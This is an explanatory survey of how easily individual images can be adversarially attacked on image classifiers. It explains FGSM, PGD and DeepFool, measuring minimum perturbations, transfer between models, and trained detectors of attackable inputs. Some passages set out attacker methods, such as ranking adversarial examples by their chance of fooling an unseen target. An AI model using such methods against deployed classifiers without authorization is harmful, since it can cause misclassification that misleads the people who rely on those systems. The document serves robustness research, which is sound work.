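# Predicting which inputs are easiest to attack, and using the predictions to choose training data

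## What makes an input easy to attack, and how is that measured?

The attackability of an input is how easily someone can change a classifier's answer by altering that input slightly. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and trucks. Small, deliberately chosen alterations can make even a very accurate classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Much of the work on them compares how well different models resist attack, but inputs also differ in how easy they are to attack. The same classifier can change its answer for one photograph after an alteration that no viewer would notice, yet keep its answer for another until the alteration is obvious.

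Anyone with the model and enough computing time can find out which of the two photographs is easier to attack by attacking both. It is less clear how well a faster calculation on the unaltered input can predict the result. A good predictor would have at least two uses. In active learning, where developers pay for labels on only a few samples, inputs close to the boundary between classes may be the ones most worth labelling. Adversarial training, a defence that repeatedly attacks the training data, would take less computation if developers attacked only the samples that are easy to attack.

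### Perturbations and budgets

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The decision boundary between two classes, such as "cat" and "truck", is the surface where their scores tie for highest. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x to push it across this boundary.

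*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives what is probably the best-known example. After a faint pattern was added to a photograph of a panda, GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled it a gibbon. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, a rule that turns the list of pixel changes into a single number. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, however many pixels change. For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04) has size 0.05 in L2 and 0.04 in L-infinity. The two norms can differ greatly on images. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has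 3,072 pixel values, and shifting all of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of about 0.55.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest change an attacker may make to an input, and it can only be interpreted if the norm is given. For CIFAR-10, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as the reference budgets of the usual benchmark. Shifting every pixel value by 0.01 is well within the first budget but exceeds the second.

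### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced alongside the panda, needs one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss L, which training reduces, is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on input x with label y. The gradient of L with respect to x shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but may make the change more visible.

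Goodfellow and colleagues explained FGSM's success by the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, FGSM changes it by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε at 8/255, the score shifts by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.017, because the effects of changing different pixels mostly cancel. Adding random noise to an image and checking whether its class changes is therefore a poor test of how easy the image is to attack.

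Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the whole cause. Some have blamed overfitting or "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) cites several studies that doubt whether such features explain everything, and it distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that work without adding or removing these features. Because no settled theory predicts which inputs are weak, researchers have to find out by measuring.

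Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, write each step as

$$x'_{i+1} = \Pi\big[\,x'_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x'_i, y)\big)\big]$$

PGD starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, moves every pixel by a small amount α, and then applies the projection Π, which clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. It then repeats these steps with a fresh gradient each time, so unlike FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the starting point, it can change direction when the loss surface curves.

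### From budgets to minimum perturbations

Both attacks address a yes-or-no question: does some perturbation within ε change the prediction? Attackability calls for a size. For sample n and model k, with F_k(x) standing for the class that the model predicts, the minimum perturbation is

$$\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F_k(x_n + \delta) \neq F_k(x_n)$$

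This quantity is also called the input margin or the distance to the decision boundary. The smaller it is, the easier the sample is to attack.

Papers differ in how they treat samples that the model already gets wrong. Raina and Gales compare the prediction after the perturbation with the model's original prediction, as in the formula. Under this convention, a misclassified sample still has a positive distance to the nearest boundary, and crossing that boundary may correct the mistake. Scionis and colleagues compare the prediction with the true label, so a misclassified sample needs no perturbation. The difference matters little for a model that is right 96 per cent of the time, but it matters more on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the models that Raina and Gales studied were right on only 72 to 83 per cent of images.

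Some work uses the reciprocal of the distance, so that a higher score means an input is easier to attack. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) defines an attackability score as one divided by the sum of the minimum perturbation and a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. The study perturbs a model's layer of human-readable concepts rather than the pixels, but the same definition works for pixels. Taking the reciprocal reverses the ranking of the samples without otherwise changing it. However, it distorts averages, because one sample at distance 0.01 scores about 100, as much as a hundred samples at distance 1 combined.

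Raina and Gales use two thresholds to turn the distance into a label, which is more convenient for many purposes. A sample is attackable if its minimum perturbation is below a strict threshold ε_a, robust if it is above a larger threshold ε_r, and neither if it falls between them. They leave this gap because a norm only approximates what people can see, and viewers vary. With FGSM, they set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39 in L-infinity. They chose these values from the distribution of the distances, without a study of human viewers, so "robust" here means hard to attack compared with the other samples.

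The labels so far depend on the model. To get one that depends less on it, Raina and Gales call a sample universally attackable if it is attackable on every model in a stated set:

$$A_n^{(M)} = \bigcap_{k \in M} A_{n,k}$$

A_{n,k} is the statement that sample n is attackable on model k. A sample is universally attackable if this holds for every model in a set M, and universally robust if the sample is robust on every model in M. Adding a model to M can only shrink the group of universally attackable samples, so the label is meaningful only when M is specified.

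An input is universally attackable if each model can be fooled by some small change to it, even if the change differs from model to model. This requires neither a universal attack nor transferability, two terms defined in the glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). A universal attack is a single perturbation that fools a model on most inputs. Transferability means that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another.

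### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the size of the minimum perturbation is the absolute value of the score divided by the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. Suppose an input has two features, the weights are (3, −4), and the model predicts class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. With an L2 budget of ε, the score can drop by at most ε times the L2 norm of the weights, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. With an L-infinity budget of ε, it can drop by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3 + 4 = 7.

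A sample with score 0.7 therefore lies 0.7/5 = 0.14 from the boundary in L2 and 0.7/7 = 0.10 in L-infinity. The L2 attack moves the input by (−0.084, 0.112), perpendicular to the boundary. The L-infinity attack moves it by (−0.1, 0.1), changing both features by the full 0.10. Either attack brings the score to exactly zero, and moving any further in the same direction changes the class. The table adds samples with scores 1.4 and 2.1 and labels all three by L-infinity distance, with ε_a = 0.15 and ε_r = 0.25.

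| Score | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | attackable |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | neither |
| 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | robust |

Applying the same two thresholds to the L2 distances would make the middle sample robust. With Raina and Gales's thresholds of 0.05 and 0.39 in L-infinity, all three samples would be neither attackable nor robust. The samples' ranking stays the same in each case, even though their labels change.

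The L-infinity attack in the example is FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for linear models with two classes, meaning that no perturbation within the same budget does more harm. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The score of a linear model also ranks samples perfectly by their distance to the decision boundary, since each distance is the score divided by the same constant. In a deep network, the steepness of the scores varies from input to input, so the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, may not rank samples by distance.

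### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

When the decision boundary is curved, a simple division no longer gives the distance to it. Researchers instead run an attack and record the smallest perturbation that works. The true minimum can't be larger than this, but it may be much smaller, because the attack can miss smaller perturbations that would also work.

The linear example also shows this effect. Suppose a weak attack changes only the first feature. For the sample with score 1.4, it needs a change of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, while a full attack needs only 0.20. Because 0.47 is above the threshold of 0.25, the sample is wrongly labeled robust under the weak attack. A better attack can overturn a "robust" label but not an "attackable" one, because a single valid perturbation below ε_a proves that the sample is attackable.

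FGSM is prone to this error on deep networks because an attacker who varies ε still searches along a single line. DeepFool, an attack built to find small perturbations, replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the class changes. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, its perturbations were 5 times smaller than FGSM's on models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and 10 times smaller on models for ImageNet (photographs). When Raina and Gales switched from FGSM to PGD, they had to lower their robust threshold from 0.39 to 0.10 and their attackable threshold from 0.05 to 0.03.

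In principle, exact verification removes the doubt by proving that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction, but there can be too many cases to check. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, with a separate linear function for each pattern of units switched on and off. If perturbations within the budget can switch 100 of the units, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to check, or about 10³⁰. Verification software can handle small networks because it rules out many patterns at once, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of units, and a large image classifier has far more than 100 that can switch. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, call the exact distance to the decision boundary intractable in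 general and use DeepFool's upper bound instead. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) still describes it as intractable for deep networks.

### The distance depends on training too

A sample's minimum perturbation depends on the model and changes as the model trains. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance from 1,000 random images to the decision boundary during training on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a collection of clothing pictures. The distance jumped during the first pass over the data, then gradually shrank, even while the error rate on new images was still falling. On average, misclassified images were markedly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

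Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the training samples using the current version of the model, then updates the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. The attacks have to be rerun throughout training because the model keeps changing. In experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, adversarial training largely stopped the decision boundary from drifting towards the images.

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* claims that distance to the decision boundary has no interpretive value in models without adversarial training. That seems too strong as a general rule, since distances on ordinary models still rank samples, and one can test whether the ranking predicts anything. The claim is partly fair, though, because nearly every image lies close to the boundary on an ordinary model, so "robust" images may be only slightly less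 fragile than the rest.

### Current practice: many attacks, one minimum

Because each attack gives an upper bound, Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) run several and keep the smallest result for each sample. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest successful perturbation instead of testing one fixed budget. One is a version of PGD that shrinks its radius after a success and widens it after a failure. The pool contains seven such attacks, most with extra runs from random starting points and all with runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

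Running the whole pool of attacks on every image would take a lot of compute, so a greedy algorithm divides a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model) among the attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to the attack that, per query, brings the combined result closest to the full pool's. The ensembles were built on 17 defended models and tested on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

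The comparison is with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that is the standard test at a single budget. On one ImageNet model, at an L2 budget of 3.0, 20.3 per cent of images were still correctly classified after AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent after the largest ensemble. The test set had 1,000 images, so using AutoAttack alone would have wrongly counted at least 48 of them as safe at that budget. The ensemble did less well in L-infinity. At the reference budgets it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 test models, though over the full range of budgets it did so on 10.

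For work on attackability, the more useful difference is that the ensemble returns a distance for every sample, which AutoAttack does not. Those distances are still upper bounds on the true minimum. They are scored against the best result from the paper's own pool of attacks, so even a score near 100 per cent doesn't show how close they are to that minimum. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so the results can overstate the robustness of defences that hide or scramble gradients. At 12,000 queries an image, testing one model on 10,000 images takes 120 million passes, and a predictor could save computation on that scale.

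### Scoring a prediction

An attackability detector is a classifier that predicts whether a clean sample is attackable. Raina and Gales trained one for images. The name is easily confused with "adversarial detection", which means trying to tell whether someone has altered an input. The two tasks can have opposite answers for the same image. An unaltered photograph may be highly attackable, and an adversarial example may be so far inside the wrong class that another small change would not alter the prediction.

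Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples are attackable, and a detector flags 250 samples, 150 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are attackable, is 150/250 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of attackable samples that it flagged, is 150/200 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

Whether 0.67 is good depends on how common attackable samples are. Let p be their share and consider a "detector" that calls every sample attackable. Its recall is 1, since it misses nothing, and its precision is p. Hence

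$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With p = 0.2 this gives 0.33, so the detector above has clearly learned something. With p = 0.5 it gives 0.67, and the same score would not show that the detector had learned anything. At p = 0.8, flagging every sample scores 0.89. An F1 value is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without p, and Raina and Gales caution that F1 varies with the prevalence of attackable samples. They also report the best F1 over all possible cut-offs on the detector's output. The lowest cut-off flags everything, so this figure can never fall below 2p/(1+p), however bad the detector is.

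AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attackable sample gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen sample that is not attackable. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever p is. But when attackable samples are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of the samples it flags are not attackable. For example, if p is 0.01 and a detector catches 90 per cent of the attackable samples and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, only about 8 per cent of the samples it flags are attackable.

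Rank correlation needs no labels or thresholds. It compares two orderings of the same samples, for instance by predicted and by measured distance. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of sample pairs that the two orderings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite order. If two rankings of four samples differ only in that the last two are swapped, Spearman's gives 0.80 and Kendall's 0.67, so values of one are not comparable with values of the other. Both range from 1 for full agreement to −1 for exact reversal, with 0 meaning no association, and neither depends on scale. An attack that overstated every minimum perturbation fivefold would therefore have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values, but at a fixed threshold it could still label many attackable samples robust.

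## Are the same inputs easy to attack on different models?

A predictor trained on one set of models can work for a new model only if inputs that are easy to attack on those models also tend to be easy to attack on the new one. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, knowing that a photograph is easy to attack on ten models would not help predict whether it is easy to attack on an eleventh.

### How much overlap counts as agreement

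Suppose 60 per cent of samples are attackable on each of three models. If the models' weaknesses are independent, 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of samples are attackable on all three, compared with 60 per cent if the same samples are attackable on every model. An observed overlap of 45 per cent would be about three-fifths of the way from independence to perfect overlap.

The overlap means little without the share of samples that are attackable on each model. If that share is 95 per cent, three independent models would overlap on 85.7 per cent of samples by chance. If it is only 10 per cent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.1 per cent, so an overlap of 5 per cent would be strong evidence of agreement.

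Raina and Gales plot the share of inputs that are universally attackable across three CIFAR-100 models as the threshold rises. This curve lies below all three single-model curves, as it would unless the models agreed perfectly, so we can't tell from its position alone how much they agree. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same definitions to text and reports the same pattern.

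For a held-out target model, Raina and Gales separate the universally attackable samples, which are attackable on the target and every seen model, from those attackable on the target but not on all the seen models. If there were three seen models, and each of the four models were attackable on 60 per cent of samples independently of the others, 13 per cent of all samples would be in the first group and 47 per cent in the second. A detector that recognised only universally attackable samples, even perfectly, would then miss most of the samples attackable on the target.

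### Transfer is not the same as a small minimum perturbation

Measuring each sample's minimum perturbation on several models and comparing the rankings directly tests whether the same samples are easy to attack on each model. Much of the published evidence is instead about transfer attacks, in which an attacker builds an adversarial example on one model (the surrogate) and tries it on another.

Whether an input is universally attackable is a different question from whether an attack on it transfers between models. Suppose model A changes its answer when an input's first feature rises by 0.1, and model B when the second feature rises by 0.1. The input is equally close to the boundary on both models, but the smallest attack on A changes only the first feature, so it doesn't change B's answer. The input may be universally attackable even though the attack doesn't transfer. Now suppose both models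 change their answer only when the first feature rises by 0.5. An attack that raises it by 0.51 transfers, although the input is hard to attack on either model.

A successful transfer, like any other successful attack, gives an upper bound on the target's minimum perturbation. A failed one proves nothing.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that the success rate alone is not a sound measure of transferability and that the measure must centre on the size of the distortion. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that transfer success correlates strongly with the smoothness of the surrogate and with the similarity between its gradients and the target model's. A low success rate may therefore be due to a poor surrogate rather than to images that are harder to attack.

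### Fragile images in ImageNet

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the transfer of attacks between models depends on the image. The study used 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38 per cent of the set, that all seven of its classifiers labelled correctly. Five classifiers were convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. The other two, ViT-B and ViT-L, were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

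The team attacked every image on each of seven models and tested the perturbed images on the other six, which gives 42 source-target pairs. They used PGD, PGD with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation. The L-infinity limit was 38/255, nearly five times the reference budget for CIFAR-10.

Averaged over the three attacks, an image transferred in about 14 of the 42 pairs, but 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 and 1,743 in more than 25. If all images were equally likely to transfer and the outcomes were independent, these averages would have a standard deviation below 2, and hardly any image would exceed 25.

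Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 images to see how much the choice of test images could change a result. For PGD attacks created on ViT-L and tested on ViT-B, the success rate averaged 67.2 per cent and ranged from 61.7 to 74.0. This range is weaker evidence than it looks because chance could produce most of it. Whatever makes individual attacks succeed, a success rate measured on 1,000 random images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws should differ by about 11 points by chance.

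Sorting the images first gives better evidence. The table shows average transfer rates, in per cent, for all images, for the tenth of images that the paper calls "hard", and for the tenth it calls "fragile".

| Attack built on → tried on | Attack | All images | Hardest tenth | Most fragile tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | PGD | 67.2 | 52.6 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | CW | 26.7 | 12.3 | 56.9 |
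| ViT-B → ViT-L | PGD | 44.7 | 27.5 | 72.8 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | CW | 14.6 | 3.8 | 44.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | PGD | 29.4 | 7.4 | 69.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | CW | 15.0 | 1.7 | 48.6 |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | PGD | 34.2 | 1.7 | 88.2 |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | CW | 12.5 | 0.0 | 62.4 |

These gaps are far too large to be sampling noise. How surprising they are depends on what "fragile" means. The tenths come from a ratio Q, computed on the unaltered image: the second-highest class probability divided by the highest. Because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities,

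$$Q = \frac{p_2}{p_1} = e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}$$

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits. The most fragile tenth is therefore the tenth with the smallest logit margins. No transfer result enters the definition, so the gap is not circular. It is partly built in all the same, since an image that barely wins its class on one model has probably not won by much on another model trained on the same data, and many perturbations could tip it over. The definition also leaves open which of the seven models supplied the ratio. If it was the target, the gap would show that the target's own margin is informative, which is a weaker claim than agreement between models.

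Under another of the paper's definitions, an image is "fragile" if random noise or a uniform shift in pixel values, within the same limit of 38/255, changed its predicted class on at least one of the seven models. This covers 9,615 images, about half the set, and adversarial examples made from them also transferred much more often than those made from the rest. But this definition is closer to circular, because if noise alone can change a model's prediction, an adversarial perturbation built on another model may succeed just by acting as noise.

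Across all images, the correlation between Q and the number of successful transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for PGD with momentum, so Q accounts for at most about a third of the variation between images. Fragile images also needed smaller changes. In successful PGD transfers from ViT-L to ViT-B, the average L-infinity perturbation was 0.04 for the most fragile tenth and 0.07 for the hardest tenth. These averages exclude failed attacks, so the full difference is probably larger.

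### How much depends on the surrogate

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, separated the effect of the image from that of the perturbation. They trained a surrogate on MNIST and built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. They tested all 100,000 on 100 target networks that had the same architecture and training data as the surrogate but different random starting weights. For each example, they recorded the share of targets it fooled.

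Most of the variation in that share came from the image. The standard deviation was 0.18 over all the examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples built from the same image. With CIFAR-10 and a larger network, the figures were 0.45 and 0.19.

The same results give a rough estimate of how often two targets disagreed. If an example fools a share s of the targets, two targets picked at random disagree about it with probability 2s(1 − s). For CIFAR-10, where the mean share was 0.36, this probability averages about 6 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if the targets' responses were unrelated. For MNIST, where the mean share was 0.08, it averages about 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if they were unrelated. The targets differed only in their starting weights, so they probably agree more than networks of different designs would.

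Katzir and Elovici nevertheless conclude that, without the target's parameters, it is practically impossible to predict whether a particular example will transfer. One reason is that outcomes could change when they swapped the surrogate for another that differed only in its starting weights. Matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome in 80 per cent of cases, but in only 27 per cent after they removed the examples that fooled no target.

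Both numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose two surrogates each succeed 20 per cent of the time and their successes are unrelated. Their results agree in 68 per cent of cases, mostly because both fail. Among the cases where at least one succeeds, their results agree in only 11 per cent. So an agreement of 27 per cent is compatible with some shared weakness, but it also means that images that transfer well from one surrogate may transfer poorly from another.

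Agreement was even weaker between different kinds of model. When Katzir and Elovici tried the MNIST examples on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, the average success rate rose from 0.08 to 0.74. The correlation between an example's success on the networks and on the forests was only 0.24.

### Ranking attacks without access to the target

Katzir and Elovici considered an attacker who needs near-certainty about one example, but an attacker who can choose among many examples needs only a good ranking of them. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), which Elovici co-wrote, offers a way to produce one.

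They define an example's expected transferability as the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from all the models the target might be. The attacker can't compute this, but can estimate it by trying the example on a few extra surrogates. Counting successes is a crude estimate, since with three surrogates there are only four possible scores. Levy and colleagues instead average how little probability each surrogate still gives to the true class y:

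$$S(x') = \frac{1}{|F_0|}\sum_{f_j \in F_0}\big(1 - \sigma_y(f_j(x'))\big)$$

Here x′ is the finished adversarial example, F₀ is the set of extra surrogates, and σ_y is the softmax probability of class y. The calculation doesn't use the target model. If three surrogates assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 to the true class, the score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6.

The experiments covered four image datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, chest X-rays and road signs) and five architectures. One model generated the attacks and three others ranked them. The target had a different architecture from all four, except that when the target was a vision transformer, the four could include a vision transformer of another size. The team removed images that the target misclassified before any attack, so that existing errors would not count as successful attacks.

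A ranking's score is the share of its top k examples that fool the target. If 200 of 1,000 examples fool the target, a perfect ranking scores 100 per cent up to k = 200 and 50 per cent at k = 400. At k = 1,000 every ranking scores 20 per cent, because all the examples are selected. In a trial with two ImageNet models of identical design, 98 per cent of the attacks fooled the surrogate but only about 20 per cent fooled the target. Across the main experiments, the ranking scored close to a perfect one, and when k was small the selected examples were often nearly certain to fool the target.

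The reactions of three models predicted the reaction of a fourth, which is good evidence that models of different designs share weaknesses. However, the score can only be calculated after an attack is finished, so it doesn't predict attackability from the clean input. Levy and colleagues also tested two scores that use only the clean input, the surrogate's confidence and its sensitivity to random noise. These gave a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target, and even then only for the top choice.

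That result looks less favourable to clean-image confidence than the gaps Ozbulak and colleagues found, perhaps because Levy and colleagues allowed much smaller perturbations, 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 elsewhere. They also took the clean-input scores from one model but their own method's ranking from three, so part of their method's advantage may come from averaging over models. Averaging the confidence score over the same three models would have made the comparison fairer.

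### Why some inputs might be weak on every model

Some explanations appeal to the geometry of the data. Raina and Gales cite proposals that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets of the input space, in directions along which natural data vary little, or just off the surface on which natural images lie. These proposals address why adversarial examples exist. They can explain why one photograph is easier to attack than another only if the local geometry differs between photographs.

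Katzir and Elovici's account comes closer to doing this. In their view, the training samples determine where the decision boundary lies in regions with plenty of data, while the random starting weights largely determine where it lies in regions with little. If so, models should agree most about inputs in well-sampled regions, but Katzir and Elovici did not test this directly.

Class overlap is a simpler explanation. ImageNet contains many similar dog breeds, and every accurate model has to draw a boundary between them. A photograph of a dog that resembles two breeds is likely to be near that boundary in all of these models. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that many transferred examples were assigned to a class close in meaning to the original. The predictive value of Q also fits this explanation, since overlapping classes should produce close runners-up. But it fits other explanations too,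 because an image can have a close runner-up that no person would think it resembles.

Models might also rely on the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggested that these features make vulnerability a property of the dataset, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). Models of different designs would then learn the same fragile patterns from the same data, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

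*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, repeats an experiment that supports this view. It perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that a network assigned each one to a random wrong class, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every training image would look mislabelled to a person, but the new network still classified 62.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes.

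The paper contributes a way to estimate how much a given attack depends on such shared patterns. The method averages the outputs of four more copies of the attacked network, each trained from a different random start. It measures how far the attack moves this average, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and divides that by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the attack shifts the other copies' average output about as much as a change of class would. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited an "adversarial bug", a weakness specific to one trained network.

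On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 64.3 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255. This share fell to 39.6 per cent at 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. The smallest successful perturbations are thus often specific to one network, which makes minimum perturbations on an unseen model harder to predict. At larger budgets the shared patterns dominate, but nearly every image can be attacked. At 8/255 the model still classified only 0.7 per cent of images correctly, so two such models would agree about almost every image, and their agreement would not show which images are easiest to attack.

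This explanation could be circular, because the score uses transfer to infer shared features, and those features are then used to explain transfer. The paper checks this by repeating the relabelling experiment with attacks built not to transfer. Accuracy on ordinary test images dropped from 62.0 to 11.3 per cent, barely above guessing, so the attacks that failed to transfer lacked useful patterns. However, the copies all had the same architecture, and the paper warns that its assumption may fail for architectures whose performance varies a lot between training runs.

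The score also applies to finished attacks. A bug in one network does not make the image safe on the others, which may have different bugs close to it.

A further experiment reduced one of the two weaknesses without reducing the other. It used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss. This cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent, but the average L-infinity perturbation needed to disturb the shared features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. The perturbation needed to disturb the shared features may be a better target for a predictor than the minimum perturbation for any single network, since it leaves out much of what is specific to that network. The averages don't show whether it ranks images consistently, because individual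 images can change rank while the mean stays at 0.013.

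## Can a trained detector find attackable images for a model it has never seen?

If classifiers share many of their weaknesses, a program could learn from some classifiers which images are easy to attack, then find such images for another classifier without attacking it. In 2023, Raina and Gales trained an attackability detector on three image classifiers and tested it on a fourth that was not used in training.

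### How the detector works

Raina and Gales estimated each image's minimum perturbation on each seen model with FGSM, then used their thresholds of 0.05 and 0.39 to label the images. They trained one set of detectors to recognise attackable images and another to recognise robust ones.

An image classifier works in two stages. An encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called the encoding, and a final stage turns the encoding into class scores. The detector takes the encoding as its input, so it can draw on what the classifier has already learned about images. There is one detector for each seen model k, a small network with a single hidden layer:

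$$p(A_{n,k}) = \sigma\big(W_1\,\sigma(W_0\,h_{n,k})\big)$$

Here h_{n,k} is model k's encoding of image n, W₀ and W₁ are the weights the detector learns, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is the estimated probability that image n is attackable on model k.

A new image goes through all three seen models, and each detector returns a probability. To estimate the probability that the image is universally attackable, on the seen models M and the target t together, Raina and Gales average the three outputs and raise the result to a power α:

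$$p(A_n^{(M+t)}) \approx \left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} p(A_{n,k})\right]^{\alpha}$$

The method requires the exponent α to be at least 1 and to grow with the number of models, because adding a model can only shrink the universally attackable group. Suppose the three outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.7, and squaring it (α = 2) gives 0.49. With a cut-off fixed in advance at 0.5, the detector would flag the image based on the average but not based on its square.

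The power α never changes the ranking of the images, since the image with the higher average also has the higher square. Raina and Gales don't give a value for α, but it doesn't affect their results, because the precision-recall curve and the best F1 depend only on the ranking.

Raina and Gales offer the plain average as an estimate for the target alone, and describe the average raised to a power as designed for universally attackable images. Both versions rank the images identically, so they get the same score. If the detector does best on universally attackable images, that must be because it learned from the seen models, not because of the power.

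Raina and Gales also tried multiplying the outputs, which did slightly worse than averaging them. A product seems to suit a label that requires every model to be vulnerable, because it penalises an image that even one model resists. This can change the ranking. For example, an image with outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a higher average than one with three outputs of 0.68, but a lower product (0.29 against 0.31).

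The formula uses no information about the target model, so an image gets the same score whether that model is an ordinary classifier or an adversarially trained one.

### The models, the data and the baselines

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For each dataset, Raina and Gales trained the classifiers on 40,000 of the training images and the detectors on the other 10,000, then tested the detectors on the test images. Training the detectors on separate images makes sense because a classifier has already fitted its own training images, so their distances to the boundary may not be typical.

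The seen models were VGG-19, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and two networks with shortcut connections between layers, ResNeXt-29 and DenseNet. The target was a Wide ResNet, which also has shortcuts and classified 96.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 81.6 per cent of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The DenseNet used for CIFAR-10 was apparently smaller than the one used for CIFAR-100, and it classified only 87.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Differences between the results on the two datasets may therefore partly reflect the change of model.

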